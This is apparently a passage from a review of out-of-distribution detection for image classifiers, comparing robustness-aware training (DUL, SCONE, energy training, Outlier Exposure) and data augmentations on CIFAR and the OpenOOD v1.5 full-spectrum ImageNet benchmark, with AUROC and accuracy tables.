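For each training outlier, $h_0$ and $h$ are the distributional uncertainty before and after fine-tuning, and the middle term penalises any increase smaller than $m$. The last term penalises any difference between the new class probabilities $p$ and the original ones $p_0$. The model's distributional uncertainty on snowy dogs may still rise, but nothing pushes their class probabilities towards uniform.

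On both CIFAR sets, DUL matched or nearly matched the best detection results and kept the baseline's accuracy on noisy images. SCONE, an earlier method designed to balance the two goals, did worse. On CIFAR-100 it kept its accuracy on noisy images but accepted 47.6% of outliers.

Adding DUL's last term to energy training also restored accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, from 79.0% to 87.5%, while FPR95 rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With Outlier Exposure, the same term restored accuracy but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%. This is expected, because Outlier Exposure trains the model to make uniform predictions, which the added term prevents.

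These results count against both the claim that robustness and good detection are the same thing and the claim that they must conflict. DUL greatly improved detection while leaving accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images within a point of the baseline. A model can have both properties, but it has to be trained for both.

### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection requires robustness by definition, because altered images of trained classes count as familiar. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three sets of such images in OpenOOD v1.5: 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. The outliers were the same as in the standard test.

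For most scores, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

These averages understate how badly the scores handle altered images, because nearly half of the familiar images in the test are ordinary photographs. Altered images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 familiar ones, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. Since AUROC is an average over pairs, the figure on altered images alone must be about 47% for MSP and about 60% for MOS. MSP therefore does about as well as chance at separating altered images of trained classes, such as paintings, from photographs of new objects.

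Training for robustness should improve detection, and it does for near-OOD images. The table shows AUROC in per cent for MSP and for SHE, a score that compares an input's features with stored patterns from the training data. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through altered image-processing networks. The accuracy figures cover ordinary and altered images together.

| Training | Standard near, MSP | Full-spectrum near, MSP | Full-spectrum near, SHE | Full-spectrum far, SHE | Accuracy |
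|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 54.4 |
| Stylised images | 75.8 | 62.1 | 66.6 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 57.8 |
| PixMix | 76.9 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 57.3 |
| RegMixup | 77.0 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 55.6 |

Every augmentation in the table raised near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test, with the largest gain, 8.5 points, coming from AugMix with SHE. In the standard test with MSP, AugMix gained only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from recognising altered images of familiar classes rather than from recognising new classes.

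Far-OOD detection with SHE didn't improve with accuracy. PixMix raised accuracy by three points but lowered far-OOD AUROC by six, while AugMix left far-OOD AUROC unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps because varied training images teach a network to rely on features that belong to the class, so outliers activate the network less. If that were the whole explanation, far-OOD detection should improve too. They say the lack of a clear benefit there needs further study.

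Richer pretraining may serve both goals better than a regulariser. On the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. This classifier was more accurate than a supervised network of the same size and better at near-OOD and far-OOD detection, in both the standard and the full-spectrum test. Part of this advantage could come from pretraining images that resemble the outliers. Li and colleagues saw AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rise sharply for networks whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the source of those outliers.
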